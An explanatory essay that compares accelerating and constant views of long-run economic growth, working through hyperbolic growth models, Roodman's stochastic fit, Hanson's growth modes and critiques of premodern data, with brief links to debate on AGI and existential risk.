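# Accelerating and constant long-run growth: what each implies for the value and the risk of the future

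## The two views and the arithmetic of growth rates

In the United States, long one of the richest economies, output per person has grown steadily for two centuries, at a little under 2 per cent a year. Over the past ten thousand years, growth in the world as a whole was almost imperceptible for most of the period and then became much faster. People who study the long-term future disagree about which record is the better guide to the coming century. On the accelerating view, the growth rate has risen through history because new and more powerful methods of optimisation kept appearing, and it will probably rise sharply again. On the straight-line view, growth will stay near its modern constant rate.

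The disagreement matters outside economics because some writers link it to how much the future is worth and how likely humanity is to lose it.

### The two views side by side

In November 2019, a mathematician writing as Jc_Mourrat posted *Assumptions about the far future and cause priority* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited resources. In the essay, three invented characters argue about whether money does more good by speeding up growth or by lowering the chance of extinction. A reader set out both views of long-run growth in a comment and said the answer depends on which kind of growth lies ahead.

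In the accelerating version, history contains several big speed-ups, and each followed the arrival of a stronger optimisation process. An optimisation process is anything that searches possibilities and steers outcomes toward some criterion, as natural selection does, or human planning, or an AI system. The commenter listed five eras:

1. physics, chemistry and plate tectonics
2. life and evolution
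3. humanity, with intelligence, culture and agriculture
4. the Enlightenment, capitalism and the Industrial Revolution
5. recursively self-improving AGI, with a question mark after it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A "recursively self-improving" AGI would improve its own design, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

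The commenter concluded from this picture that the future could be very valuable, because AGI would allow very rapid growth and let its makers thoroughly reshape the world as they want. The commenter also concluded that the future faces existential risk, because a new optimisation process does not by default respect the values of earlier ones. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of the future's value.

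The commenter called the other view the "God of Straight Lines". On this view, growth continues at roughly 2 per cent a year because "that is what always happens". AI raises productivity, but not dramatically, and only makes up for the decline of older sources of productivity growth. Humanity may still settle other star systems, but slowly, and growth never gets near 50 per cent a year. This future is worth a good deal less, but it is also safer, because progress comes in small steps and people stay in control throughout. The nickname seems to be borrowed. A 2018 blog post, *Is science slowing down*, credits "Gods Of Straight Lines" to the blogger Scott Alexander and applies it to the oddly regular progress of GDP, technology and athletic records.

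The commenter concluded from the two views that work on AI safety lowers risk in the worlds that matter most, so it deserves more weight than the probability of those worlds alone would suggest.

Each view combines a forecast about growth with a theory of what causes growth, a claim about value and a claim about danger, and a person can accept one part and reject the rest. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, predicts extreme danger without a long economic boom. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper that compares scenarios for world output, quotes his expectation that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

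The list of eras also starts long before the period economists can measure. Estimates of world output are very speculative before about 10,000 BCE. Only one of the three past transitions on the list, from the third era to the fourth, came after that date. Farming, which economic historians usually treat as a separate revolution, falls within the third era. Economists can therefore use the record to test whether growth has sped up, but it provides little evidence on whether life sped things up compared with plate tectonics, or on what units to use for that comparison.

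### Growth rates, doubling times and straight lines

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase per year as a share of its current size. If y is the quantity and y′ the speed at which it rises, the growth rate is y′/y, which is also the slope of the natural logarithm of y over time. An economy of 100 that adds 2 in a year has grown by 2 per cent, and so has an economy of 1,000 that adds 20.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate. It can be very slow, though people often use the word for anything that grows fast. Because the rate is constant, the doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double, is constant too. It is about 70 years at 1 per cent a year, 35 years at 2 per cent, and two years and eight months at 30 per cent.

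The vertical axis of a logarithmic chart gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from $1 billion to $10 billion is as tall as the step from $10 billion to $100 billion. Roodman (2020) explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that any quantity with a fixed doubling time, and therefore a constant growth rate, follows a straight line on such a chart. The steepness of the line shows the growth rate. The line bends upward if the growth rate rises and flattens if it falls. It can flatten even while the quantity increases by more each year than it did the year before.

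Small differences in growth rate compound into very large differences in output. Over 35 years, an economy doubles at 2 per cent annual growth and grows almost ten-thousandfold at 30 per cent. Open Philanthropy's report *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* cites a definition of "transformative" AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. A century of growth at 5 per cent would fall between the two views. It would depart from the constant-growth trend but stay far below the explosion that most proponents of acceleration have in mind, and neither view, as the commenter stated it, does much to address that case.

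### What grows at 2 per cent

"Two per cent growth" can refer to several different quantities, and writers on both sides slide between them.

The broadest measure is gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy in a year, adjusted for inflation. Roodman estimates that it was about $74 trillion in 2019, twice its level in 2000, in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in price levels between countries. A doubling in 19 years is growth of about 3.7 per cent a year, well above 2 per cent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* takes 2.07 per cent as the historical trend for global GDP. Such figures can change a good deal with the choice of years and price adjustment, so a 2 per cent rate for the world total is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

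Total output is the population multiplied by the average output per person. When growth rates are small, the growth rate of total output is very nearly the sum of the growth rates of population and output per person. If the population grows by 1 per cent and output per person by 2 per cent, total output grows by about 3 per cent.

Growth has been steadiest in a still narrower measure, output per person in the countries at the technological frontier, above all the United States. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, which compounds to nearly a thirtyfold rise over two centuries. Poorer countries have often grown faster, but much of that looks like catching up, since a country can adopt in a few decades what the leaders took a century to invent. Japan grew very fast in this way and then slowed.

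Even in the United States, output per person has grown at a steady rate but total output has not. American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. If output per person grew at its long-run average rate in both decades, growth in total output fell by almost half, from about 4.6 per cent a year to about 2.4 per cent.

The usual forecast for the world also adds population growth to growth in output per person. Roodman notes that world population growth falls from about 1 per cent a year now to 0.7 per cent by 2100 under the high variant of the United Nations' projection. If output per person in every country ended up growing at close to the frontier's 1.7 per cent, total growth would settle at around 2.4 per cent, and he gives the conventional expectation as 2.5 per cent or less. Someone who holds the constant-growth view should therefore expect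 world growth to decline somewhat from its recent pace, so "growth stays the same" describes that view only loosely.

The evidence for both views can be accurate, because some of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. The long record of acceleration tracks total output, which rises with population. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so GWP grew mostly because population did. The shorter record of constant growth tracks average output per person in rich countries.

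Arguments about technology often use another measure, total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. Suppose that a country's workforce and its stock of machines and buildings each grow by 1 per cent in a year, while its output grows by 2 per cent. If the extra labour and capital alone would have raised output in proportion, they account for one percentage point of the growth, and the other point is a rise in TFP. Economists attribute this remainder to better technology and organisation, though it also includes anything they have failed to measure. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes productivity growth as getting more value from the same or fewer inputs, and holds that sustained growth depends mainly on it. When the commenter predicts that AI will make people more productive while older sources of improvement run out, they are in effect predicting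 that TFP will keep rising at about its usual rate.

### When the growth rate depends on size

One short formula covers both a constant growth rate and a rising one:

g = s · y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is output, and s is a positive constant that sets the general pace. The scale exponent B determines how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy.

If B is zero, y^B equals 1 whatever the size of the economy, so g equals s. This is exponential growth, the simplest version of the straight-line view. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows at a faster percentage rate. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the growth rate doubles if B = 1 and rises by about 41 per cent if B = 0.5.

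Growth of this second kind is hyperbolic, and unlike exponential growth, its formula gives infinite output after a finite time. If an economy with B = 1 takes 100 years to double for the first time, it is then twice as large and growing at twice the rate, so the next doubling takes 50 years. The one after that takes 25, then 12.5, and so on. The infinite sum 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … equals 200, so the formula gives infinite output at year 200.

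| Output, as a multiple of the start | Year reached at a constant 2 per cent | Year reached with B = 1 | Growth rate at that moment with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 35 | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 70 | 150 | 2% |
| 8 | 105 | 175 | 4% |
| 16 | 140 | 187.5 | 8% |
| 32 | 175 | 193.8 | 16% |
| 64 | 210 | 196.9 | 32% |

The constant-rate economy is larger until about year 196, when the hyperbolic economy overtakes it and, within four years, far exceeds it. At year 150, both are growing at exactly 2 per cent, so a statistician who measured only that year's growth could not tell which economy it was. The two differ in how their growth rates change over time, but seeing this takes decades of data, and wars, recessions and bad statistics easily obscure it.

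The date of infinity follows from the current growth rate. Solving the equation, as Roodman does, gives

y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

where y₀ is output at the start and t is the time since then. When B is positive, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(B × g₀), where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. An economy growing at 2 per cent with B = 1 has 50 years to go; with B = 0.5 it has 100. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a research group's analysis of GWP estimates, reports about 200 years from the time when growth is 1 per cent, which is what the formula gives for B = 0.5.

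No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the formula must fail before its final date. A person can hold the accelerating view without believing that output will become infinite, or even that growth follows a smooth curve. The commenter's eras suggest something more like a series of growth modes, each with a roughly constant rate much higher than the one before.

B can also be negative, in which case growth slows as the economy gets larger. (At B = −1 the economy adds the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth dwindles toward zero.) Slowing growth is a third possibility that the commenter's pair leaves out, and a reply in the same thread pointed to it, citing Tyler Cowen and Ben Southwood's *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*

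### Which view is the outside view

Forecasters distinguish an inside view, which reasons from the particulars of the case, from an outside view, which starts from how similar cases have turned out. The distinction comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people forecast more accurately when they add an outside view to their inside view. Outside views are seen as more sober, so the straight-line view would gain a good deal of credibility if it were the outside view here and the accelerating view were a clever story about AI.

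The commenter at first meant to call the straight-line view the outside view and acceleration the inside view, and thought of the straight-line view as the "epistemically modest" one, but decided that both have decent outside-view support. Roodman reverses the labels. He calls the expectation of 2.5 per cent or less the inside view because it rests on particulars such as falling birth rates and the limits of catch-up growth. Acceleration is his outside view because it comes from fitting a simple model to thousands of years of GWP and ignoring those particulars.

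Whether long-run growth looks constant or accelerating depends on how far back the record goes. Open Philanthropy finds growth roughly constant since 1900 but much faster than in earlier history, and argues that 120 steady years are not enough to rule out another rise. This justifies giving acceleration some probability, but doesn't make it likely. AI Impacts reads the long record as consistent with extreme increases in the growth rate, but also finds that growth has fallen well behind the accelerating trend over the last half-century, and does not settle which pattern should count for more. The long record includes past changes of growth regime, which is the kind of event in dispute, while the short record has far better data and describes an economy much more like the present one, with low birth rates and organised research. Neither is obviously the right set of similar cases, so calling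 the constant-growth view "modest" requires an argument.

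## Growth that speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger

One version of the accelerating view holds that the human population or economy has followed a single rule from the Stone Age to the present, rather than passing through separate eras of growth. The rule is g = s · y^B, with B above zero and the same values of B and s throughout. On this view, growth during the farming and industrial revolutions was somewhat faster than the rule predicts.

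### The doomsday formula of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, were the first to fit such a rule to population figures. They compared people with fruit flies in a milk bottle, which compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise. People can communicate and form coalitions against the hazards of nature, and a larger coalition may be more effective. If so, the human growth rate should rise with numbers.

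They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve:

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

N is the population and τ is the number of years left until the date at which the formula gives infinity. The curve corresponds to B of about 1.01, and each doubling takes roughly half the time that remains. The curve differed from the population estimates by about 7 per cent on average. It reaches infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. The exact day was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the whole formula tongue-in-cheek. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) appeared two weeks after the paper. According to the paper, its readers' great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because technology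 had always kept up with population growth, but would be "squeezed to death".

As of early October 2026, the date is five weeks away. The formula now gives a world population of about 1.7 trillion, but the actual population is a little over 8 billion. The table compares the formula's results with the population figures that Roodman compiled.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Annual growth by the formula |
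|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 5.9% |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 | 12.6% |

The forecast looked accurate for three decades. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was still ahead of the formula. On Roodman's figures the two were level. But the growth rate had peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. It was about 1.5 per cent in 1994, when the formula required 3, and had fallen to about 1 per cent by 2019. The slowdown was not obvious from population totals because they respond slowly to changes in the growth rate.

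The forecast by von Foerster and colleagues extended only 4 per cent further in time than their data, but a hyperbolic curve doubles infinitely many times in that last 4 per cent. The short extension therefore gives little support to their argument that the forecast was safe. They also wanted governments to stop the growth by roughly halving the birth rate. Births per woman did halve, from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

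### Why more people might mean faster growth

The engineers' curve fit the data well, but they had only a loose idea of the mechanism behind it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the same kind of curve from economic assumptions. His simplest model has four steps.

1. **Land limits output.** Let A be the level of technology and p the population, and hold the amount of land fixed. Output is A · p^α, where α is between 0 and 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is A / p^(1−α).
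2. **Population grows to the limit of the food supply.** Suppose people need an income of m to maintain their numbers. If they earn more, the population rises until income is back at m. Setting A / p^(1−α) equal to m gives p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)). Kremer puts α at about two-thirds, and then a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.
3. **More people have more ideas.** Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows at a rate r · p, where r measures how inventive the average person is.
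4. **The loop closes.** By step 2, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. By step 3, technology grows at the rate r · p. So the growth rate of population is [r/(1−α)] · p, which is proportional to population itself.

This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1. A population of 200 million has twice as many inventors as one of 100 million, and each invention feeds twice as many people without taking more work to discover.

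Step 2 is Thomas Malthus's theory. Its central hypothesis, as Ashraf and Galor (2011) describe it in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, is that better technology before the industrial age raised incomes only temporarily and eventually produced a larger but hardly richer population.

Step 3 is easier to doubt, because inventions may not raise technology by a constant percentage. Kremer shows that if each one adds only a fixed amount, so that progress gets proportionally harder, population growth is proportional to p^α. B then falls from 1 to about two-thirds, but growth still accelerates.

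Kremer also tests whether technology could speed up by itself, regardless of population size. To match the population record, the growth rate of technology would then have to rise eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate rose nowhere near eightfold.

The model's prediction applies to the world as a whole or to regions with no contact with each other. It doesn't imply that populous countries should be rich, because a small country like Belgium can use ideas from anywhere. Among societies that were cut off from one another, Kremer found faster technological change in those with more land, which therefore started with more people. This is useful support because it doesn't depend on the long time series that suggested the theory.

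That series runs from 125,000 people a million years ago to 5.3 billion in 1990. Over that span, annual population growth rose from about 0.0003 per cent to about 2 per cent. Across 37 periods, each extra billion people went with 0.524 percentage points more annual growth, with a standard error (how far chance alone would typically move the estimate) of 0.026. The fitted line implies roughly zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. The slope barely changed when everything before 200 BCE was left out, but it roughly doubled, to 1.11, in a sample of 11 evenly spaced dates. The data therefore support a positive relationship much better than they support any particular slope.

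Kremer did not expect an explosion, and he thought the date predicted in 1960 was a joke. In the fuller version of his model, population cannot keep up with technology forever, so incomes start to rise. Once incomes are high enough, people have fewer children. He could therefore explain why growth had sped up in the past and still expect it to slow.

### The record as a list of doubling times

The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes the argument without equations in his blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, where he lists how long each successive doubling of world output took. His figures come from the economist DeLong's (1998) estimates of output over the very long run.

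| Doubling ended in | 1000 | 1570 | 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years it took | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

Christiano estimates that the economic doubling under way when he wrote would take more than 20 years, and he acknowledges that growth had slowed for four decades. He still thinks the "smart money" is on acceleration resuming, and describes a possible future in which the economy doubles in 20 years, then 10, 5, 2 and 1, and then in six months. He has little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. He considers extending forty years of slower growth indefinitely to be at least as speculative, and says that doing so "just makes it feel more like common sense".

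A reader replied that the recent slowdown is unprecedented. World growth was about 6 per cent in the mid-1960s and about 3.5 per cent after the economy had doubled three more times. Earlier in history, growth had always been clearly faster after three doublings, apart from brief fluctuations. The fastest growth may already have happened. Christiano answered that he had used a version of DeLong's figures that leaves out the value of new kinds of goods, and that he had not checked them closely.

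The choice of figures does alter the recent entries. On Roodman's estimates, output doubled between 1960 and 1975, again by about 1998 and again by about 2016, so the doublings took about 15, 22 and 19 years. This is roughly what constant growth would look like, rather than a continuing slowdown or a return to acceleration.

The list also gives no firm date for infinite output. AI Impacts extrapolated DeLong's figures from different periods and got a date between 1700 and 2000 using the data for 0 to 500 CE, around 2100 using the data for 500 to 1000, and in the late twentieth century using the data for 1300 to 1950.

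### Building chance into the growth process

These curves leave out chance events or add them only at the end. Kremer's statistical method treats the growth between two dates as the model's prediction plus one random error. But in an accelerating economy the effects of chance events compound. A plague that halves output also lowers the growth rate for generations, because a smaller economy grows more slowly, and an early invention brings all the later ones forward. The error that builds up over a thousand years is therefore different in kind from the error over ten, and the long record has intervals of both lengths between its data points.

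Roodman dealt with this by adding a small random shock at every instant. His equation, written with Y for output, is

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the accelerating growth already described, in which people reinvest part of what they produce and the return rises with scale. The second allows for steady decay, as knowledge is lost and things wear out. In the third, dW is a random push, upward or downward, and σ sets how strong the pushes are. Running the equation repeatedly from the same starting point therefore gives a different history each time, such as one in which the wheel arrives a thousand years early or one in which it never arrives. Roodman chose this form for the random term because it makes the equation solvable, and he accepts that it may overstate or understate how much luck there was.

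He tested the method on simulated histories for which he knew the true B. Estimates from Kremer's method scattered almost three times as widely around the true value as estimates from this one.

He then fitted the equation to about three dozen estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The earliest figures, such as about $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE, are population estimates multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. He used one figure per decade after 1950, because annual data mix short business cycles into the trend.

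The best estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by about 46 per cent. Starting from output in 2019, the model implies an even chance that output becomes infinite by 2047, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that it never does. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson restates the forecast in finite terms, as an even chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

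The year depends heavily on which data go in.

| Data | B | Median year of explosion | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
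| World population from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 |

Roodman only mildly prefers the first row. The population figures give a much later date because they include the fall in birth rates. The errors in the ancient figures are large, but they affect the date less than one might expect. When he cut the oldest estimates by almost two-thirds, and later ones by less, the date moved to 2050. When he raised them on the same scale, it moved to 2043.

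Roodman ran 99 simulated histories from the start of the million-year series, and in 98 of them the economy never took off. Either human civilisation was extraordinarily lucky to develop, and we are here to notice only because it did, or the equation leaves out something important about early history. Roodman thinks the equation is surely incomplete.

The odds of 1 in 10^69 hold only if the equation is true, and they don't account for the chance that it isn't. Roodman's statistics also firmly reject constant growth as a description of the whole record. That is only weak evidence against the straight-line view, because someone can expect 2 per cent growth in the coming century without believing that the economy grew at that rate in 5000 BCE.

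### Where the fit fails

High and low results come in runs. If the equation were right, actual output would fall at random places within the range predicted for each date, and a high result at one date would not help predict the next. Instead, output landed higher and higher in its predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and from 1960 onward each figure landed lower than the one before. Roodman also refitted the equation at each date using only earlier data, which is closer to a real forecast. Compared with those predictions, output was above expectation in the first century of the industrial revolution and below it after 1960.

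His estimates imply that the world economy should have been growing at about 0.7 per cent a year at its 1870 size and 1.2 per cent at its 1913 size, but actual growth averaged about 2.1 per cent over that period. At its 2019 size, it should have been growing at about 7 per cent a year, but growth averaged 3.5 per cent in the 2010s.

This gap also explains why 2047 is so close. The equation's forecast depends only on the size of the economy, not on how fast it has been growing. Decades of growth below its predictions count as chance, so the forecast still starts at about 7 per cent for the next year. If growth instead starts at the actual 3.5 per cent and accelerates with the same B, the formula puts the date of infinity about 52 years away, around 2071.

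Runs of misses in the same direction suggest that something other than chance first sped growth up and later held it back. Davidson argues that anyone using a model in which new ideas get harder to find and the population has stopped responding to output would expect the later misses. One reader of Roodman's post on the model commented that models of the early growth of anything tend to stop working at some point, and that this one stopped working when people no longer had more children as they got richer.

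The predicted date of the explosion has also moved later as data were added. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median prediction was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data moved it to 2047, so the explosion went from 31 years away to 28. With DeLong's estimates instead of his own, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022, which has passed.

Sibani and Rasmussen (2020) met the same problem with different assumptions in *Human wealth evolution*. They assumed that wealth grows through human contact and that part of it is spent on better communication, which brings more contact. Fitted to about eight centuries of output per person, their equation reaches infinity in 2023 for Sweden, 2026 for the United Kingdom and 2045 for France. They took these dates as a sign that one period of social evolution was ending and another beginning, not as forecasts of infinite wealth. That interpretation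 is much harder to disprove than the dates themselves.

### What an infinity in a model can mean

A model that predicts infinity has left something out. Roodman quotes the physicists Johansen and Sornette, who hold that the points where models reach infinity "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The kind of change to expect depends on what the model left out.

One omission is delay, since the equation treats invention, investment and the spread of ideas as continuous and instant. This assumption may be harmless when an economy grows by 1 per cent a year, but it could hardly be true at 1 per cent an hour. Allowing for delay would make the predicted increase in output enormous rather than infinite. Roodman thinks such an increase is possible, with artificial intelligence its most plausible cause.

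The equation also leaves out people's choices. It fixes the share of output that goes into each kind of investment, whatever the conditions, but people who expected an upheaval might save more, save less, or try to stop it.

Growth also faces physical limits, because everything the economy does uses up usable energy, and the supply on Earth is capped by what arrives from the sun and the planet's interior. But Roodman found that a fixed stock of natural resources was not enough to prevent the explosion in a larger model with separate equations for technology, capital, population and skills. Resources contributed little to output in that model, and better technology more than made up for their scarcity.

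He then changed only how resources behaved. They renewed themselves by 0.1 per cent a year, but production used them up, and did so faster as it grew. The renewal brought the take-off forward by about a thousand years. But as output shot upward, it consumed resources far faster than they could recover. The stock of resources plunged, and output fell to almost nothing.

Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, not least because people would respond to the danger. The numbers are illustrative, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how likely a collapse is. But it does weaken a common objection to the accelerating view, that any theory leading to infinity must be absurd. With one realistic addition, the same feedback produced a finite boom and a crash instead of an infinity.

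Roodman's broader conclusion is that steady growth is almost impossible when output feeds back into every input, because the economy either dwindles or explodes. The standard growth model of the 1950s, due to Robert Solow and Trevor Swan, settles into steady growth because some inputs, such as labour and technology, are assumed to grow at a constant rate for reasons outside the economy. Roodman removed that assumption. In one pair of simulations, he started technology, capital and skills at 0.03117 in the first and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy took off around 1800, and the second decayed into permanent poverty.

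He infers that the world system may be less stable than growth theory and two calm centuries in the rich countries suggest. In his post for Open Philanthropy, he allows for both explosion and collapse, and thinks a mixture of the two impulses is more likely than either alone. The inference depends on the assumption that output still feeds back into every input. For most of history it did, because more food meant more people. Since the mid-twentieth century that link has weakened, and in many countries reversed, so a model that assumes it will exaggerate the instability of the present economy unless something else, such as machines that do the work of researchers, replaces it.

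## Growth that jumps from one era to the next

World output ran above Roodman's smooth curve in the first century of industry and below it after 1960. One possible explanation is that growth stayed at a nearly constant rate for very long periods and changed pace only when a new way of producing things took over, as farming did and then industry. On this account, a century of steady growth is weak evidence that the pace will never change again, because growth within earlier eras was steady too.

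### Three modes and how they combine

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave this account a mathematical form in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He revised the paper several times, and the figures below come from the May 2000 version.

Hanson took DeLong's estimates of world output and replaced the figures before 10,000 BCE with two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people around two million BCE and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. This gave him 54 data points. He then modeled output as a combination of several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. The faster-growing ones start so small that they make no visible difference for a long time, but they eventually come to dominate output.

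The simplest way to combine them is to add them up. Hanson preferred a formula that allows a takeover to be quick or slow:

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's contribution, y is the new mode's, and a is a number he estimated from the data. If a is 1, the two contributions add. If a is large, the total stays close to the larger one, so growth switches abruptly from the old rate to the new. If a is just above zero, the growth rate changes gradually over a long period. Economists call this formula a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination. With three modes, it fitted the data with an average error of 1.7 per cent.

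| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part | How much it enlarged the economy | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | about 480 times | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 190 times | about 240 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 590 times so far | about 150 times |

The enlargement figures compare output at the end of each mode's period with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. There was no economy before hunting, so Hanson compared hunting with the growth of animal brains. The largest animal brain has doubled about every 34 million years since animals became common in the fossil record, some 550 million years ago.

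His estimate of a was 2.4 for the change to farming, which implies a fairly sharp transition. That is plausible, because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. His estimate for the change to industry was 0.094, which implies a very gradual one. Better farming released workers for industry, and industry supplied farms with better tools, so the old and new modes helped each other.

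The second change is very gradual. With Hanson's numbers, the growth rate takes about 430 years to go from one-tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the farming rate and the industrial rate, and it reaches the midpoint in 2020. In his formula, growth at the midpoint is the average of the two rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year. Actual growth in the 2010s was well below that, so Hanson's model overestimates recent growth, though by less than Roodman's does.

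Roodman also objects that the model has no real theory behind it. Taken literally, it implies that the seeds of every economic revolution were already present two million years ago, growing at their own rates but too small to notice. The formula doesn't make the start of the next mode depend on the state of the economy. Hanson suggests that a mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, but the equation he fitted doesn't include this condition.

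### A forecast of doubling every two weeks

Hanson then asked what would happen if the next change resembled the earlier ones. Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by each of the three past speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. By December 2000, he was describing the next doubling time as only days, and he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" such a growth mode within the next century.

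To estimate when the next growth mode would begin, Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. When he counted doublings of total output, the two earlier economic modes implied that the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The brain-growth era, which lasted for more doublings, implied 2072. He then counted only the doublings of a mode's own contribution while that contribution was the largest, which gave 2067, 2075 or 2120.

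To illustrate such a change, Hanson worked through a case in which it first becomes noticeable in 2041. That year the growth rate rises by only 6 per cent of its previous value, for example from 3 per cent to about 3.2 per cent. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Even a "slow" new mode, with output doubling every two years, would be over in forty years if it lasted for twenty doublings. Hanson thinks growth would probably reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the change.

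Hanson tested the method by fitting it to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century, when output rose 37-fold. A version that simply added four modes predicted a 35-fold rise. The CES version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition at 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the final doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years with the shorter data and 6.3 with the full series. Hanson concluded that his method estimates growth rates better than dates.

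### What two or three transitions can support

If Hanson is right to treat every speed-up as a random draw from the same distribution, the next one has a one in four chance of being larger than all three past speed-ups and a one in four chance of being smaller. The chance that it falls outside their range is therefore one in two. The close agreement among the three forecasts, which run from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, doesn't make the true value likely to lie between them. If growth in brain size is not a fair comparison for growth in output, only two past draws remain, and the chance rises to two in three.

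The hundredfold pattern also depends on the choice of formula. The version with four added modes fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent, but it needs an extra mode that begins in 1730 and has a doubling time of 58 years. In that version, growth sped up about 15-fold in the eighteenth century and about fourfold around 1900, and the next doubling time could be between 18 days and four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), written in June 1998 before the first draft, gave a range of one month to four years.

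Even the CES version's 150-fold speed-up for industry depends on a growth rate that the world has never reached. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson puts the doubling time over the last century at about 15 years, roughly 60 times faster than under farming. Another 60-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time to about three months, which would still transform the world. The broad claim that a new mode could be many times faster therefore holds under all these changes of method, but the precise figure of two weeks does not.

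Hanson's method assumes that another transition will happen and estimates its size and timing, so none of this is evidence about whether one will happen.

### How little anyone knows about premodern growth

Hanson, Kremer and Roodman all rely on figures for periods when nobody measured output and few governments counted people. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, but scholars have much thinner evidence for most places and dates. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data for the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

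Output figures are even less reliable than population figures. DeLong noticed that in the modern data before the Second World War, faster population growth went with higher income. According to Equitable Growth, an economics research centre, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more output per person. If the same relationship held before 1820, incomes in that period can be inferred from population growth. But an error in the population estimates then enters the output series twice, once through the number of people and again through their estimated income.

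The most thorough critique of this evidence is *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance. Garfinkel examined the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. His main alternative was that the growth rate rose only once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, with no upward trend before then.

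He found very little support for the rising trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. If so, nearly ten thousand years of the record is based on a guess by someone who may already have had a theory of how populations grow.

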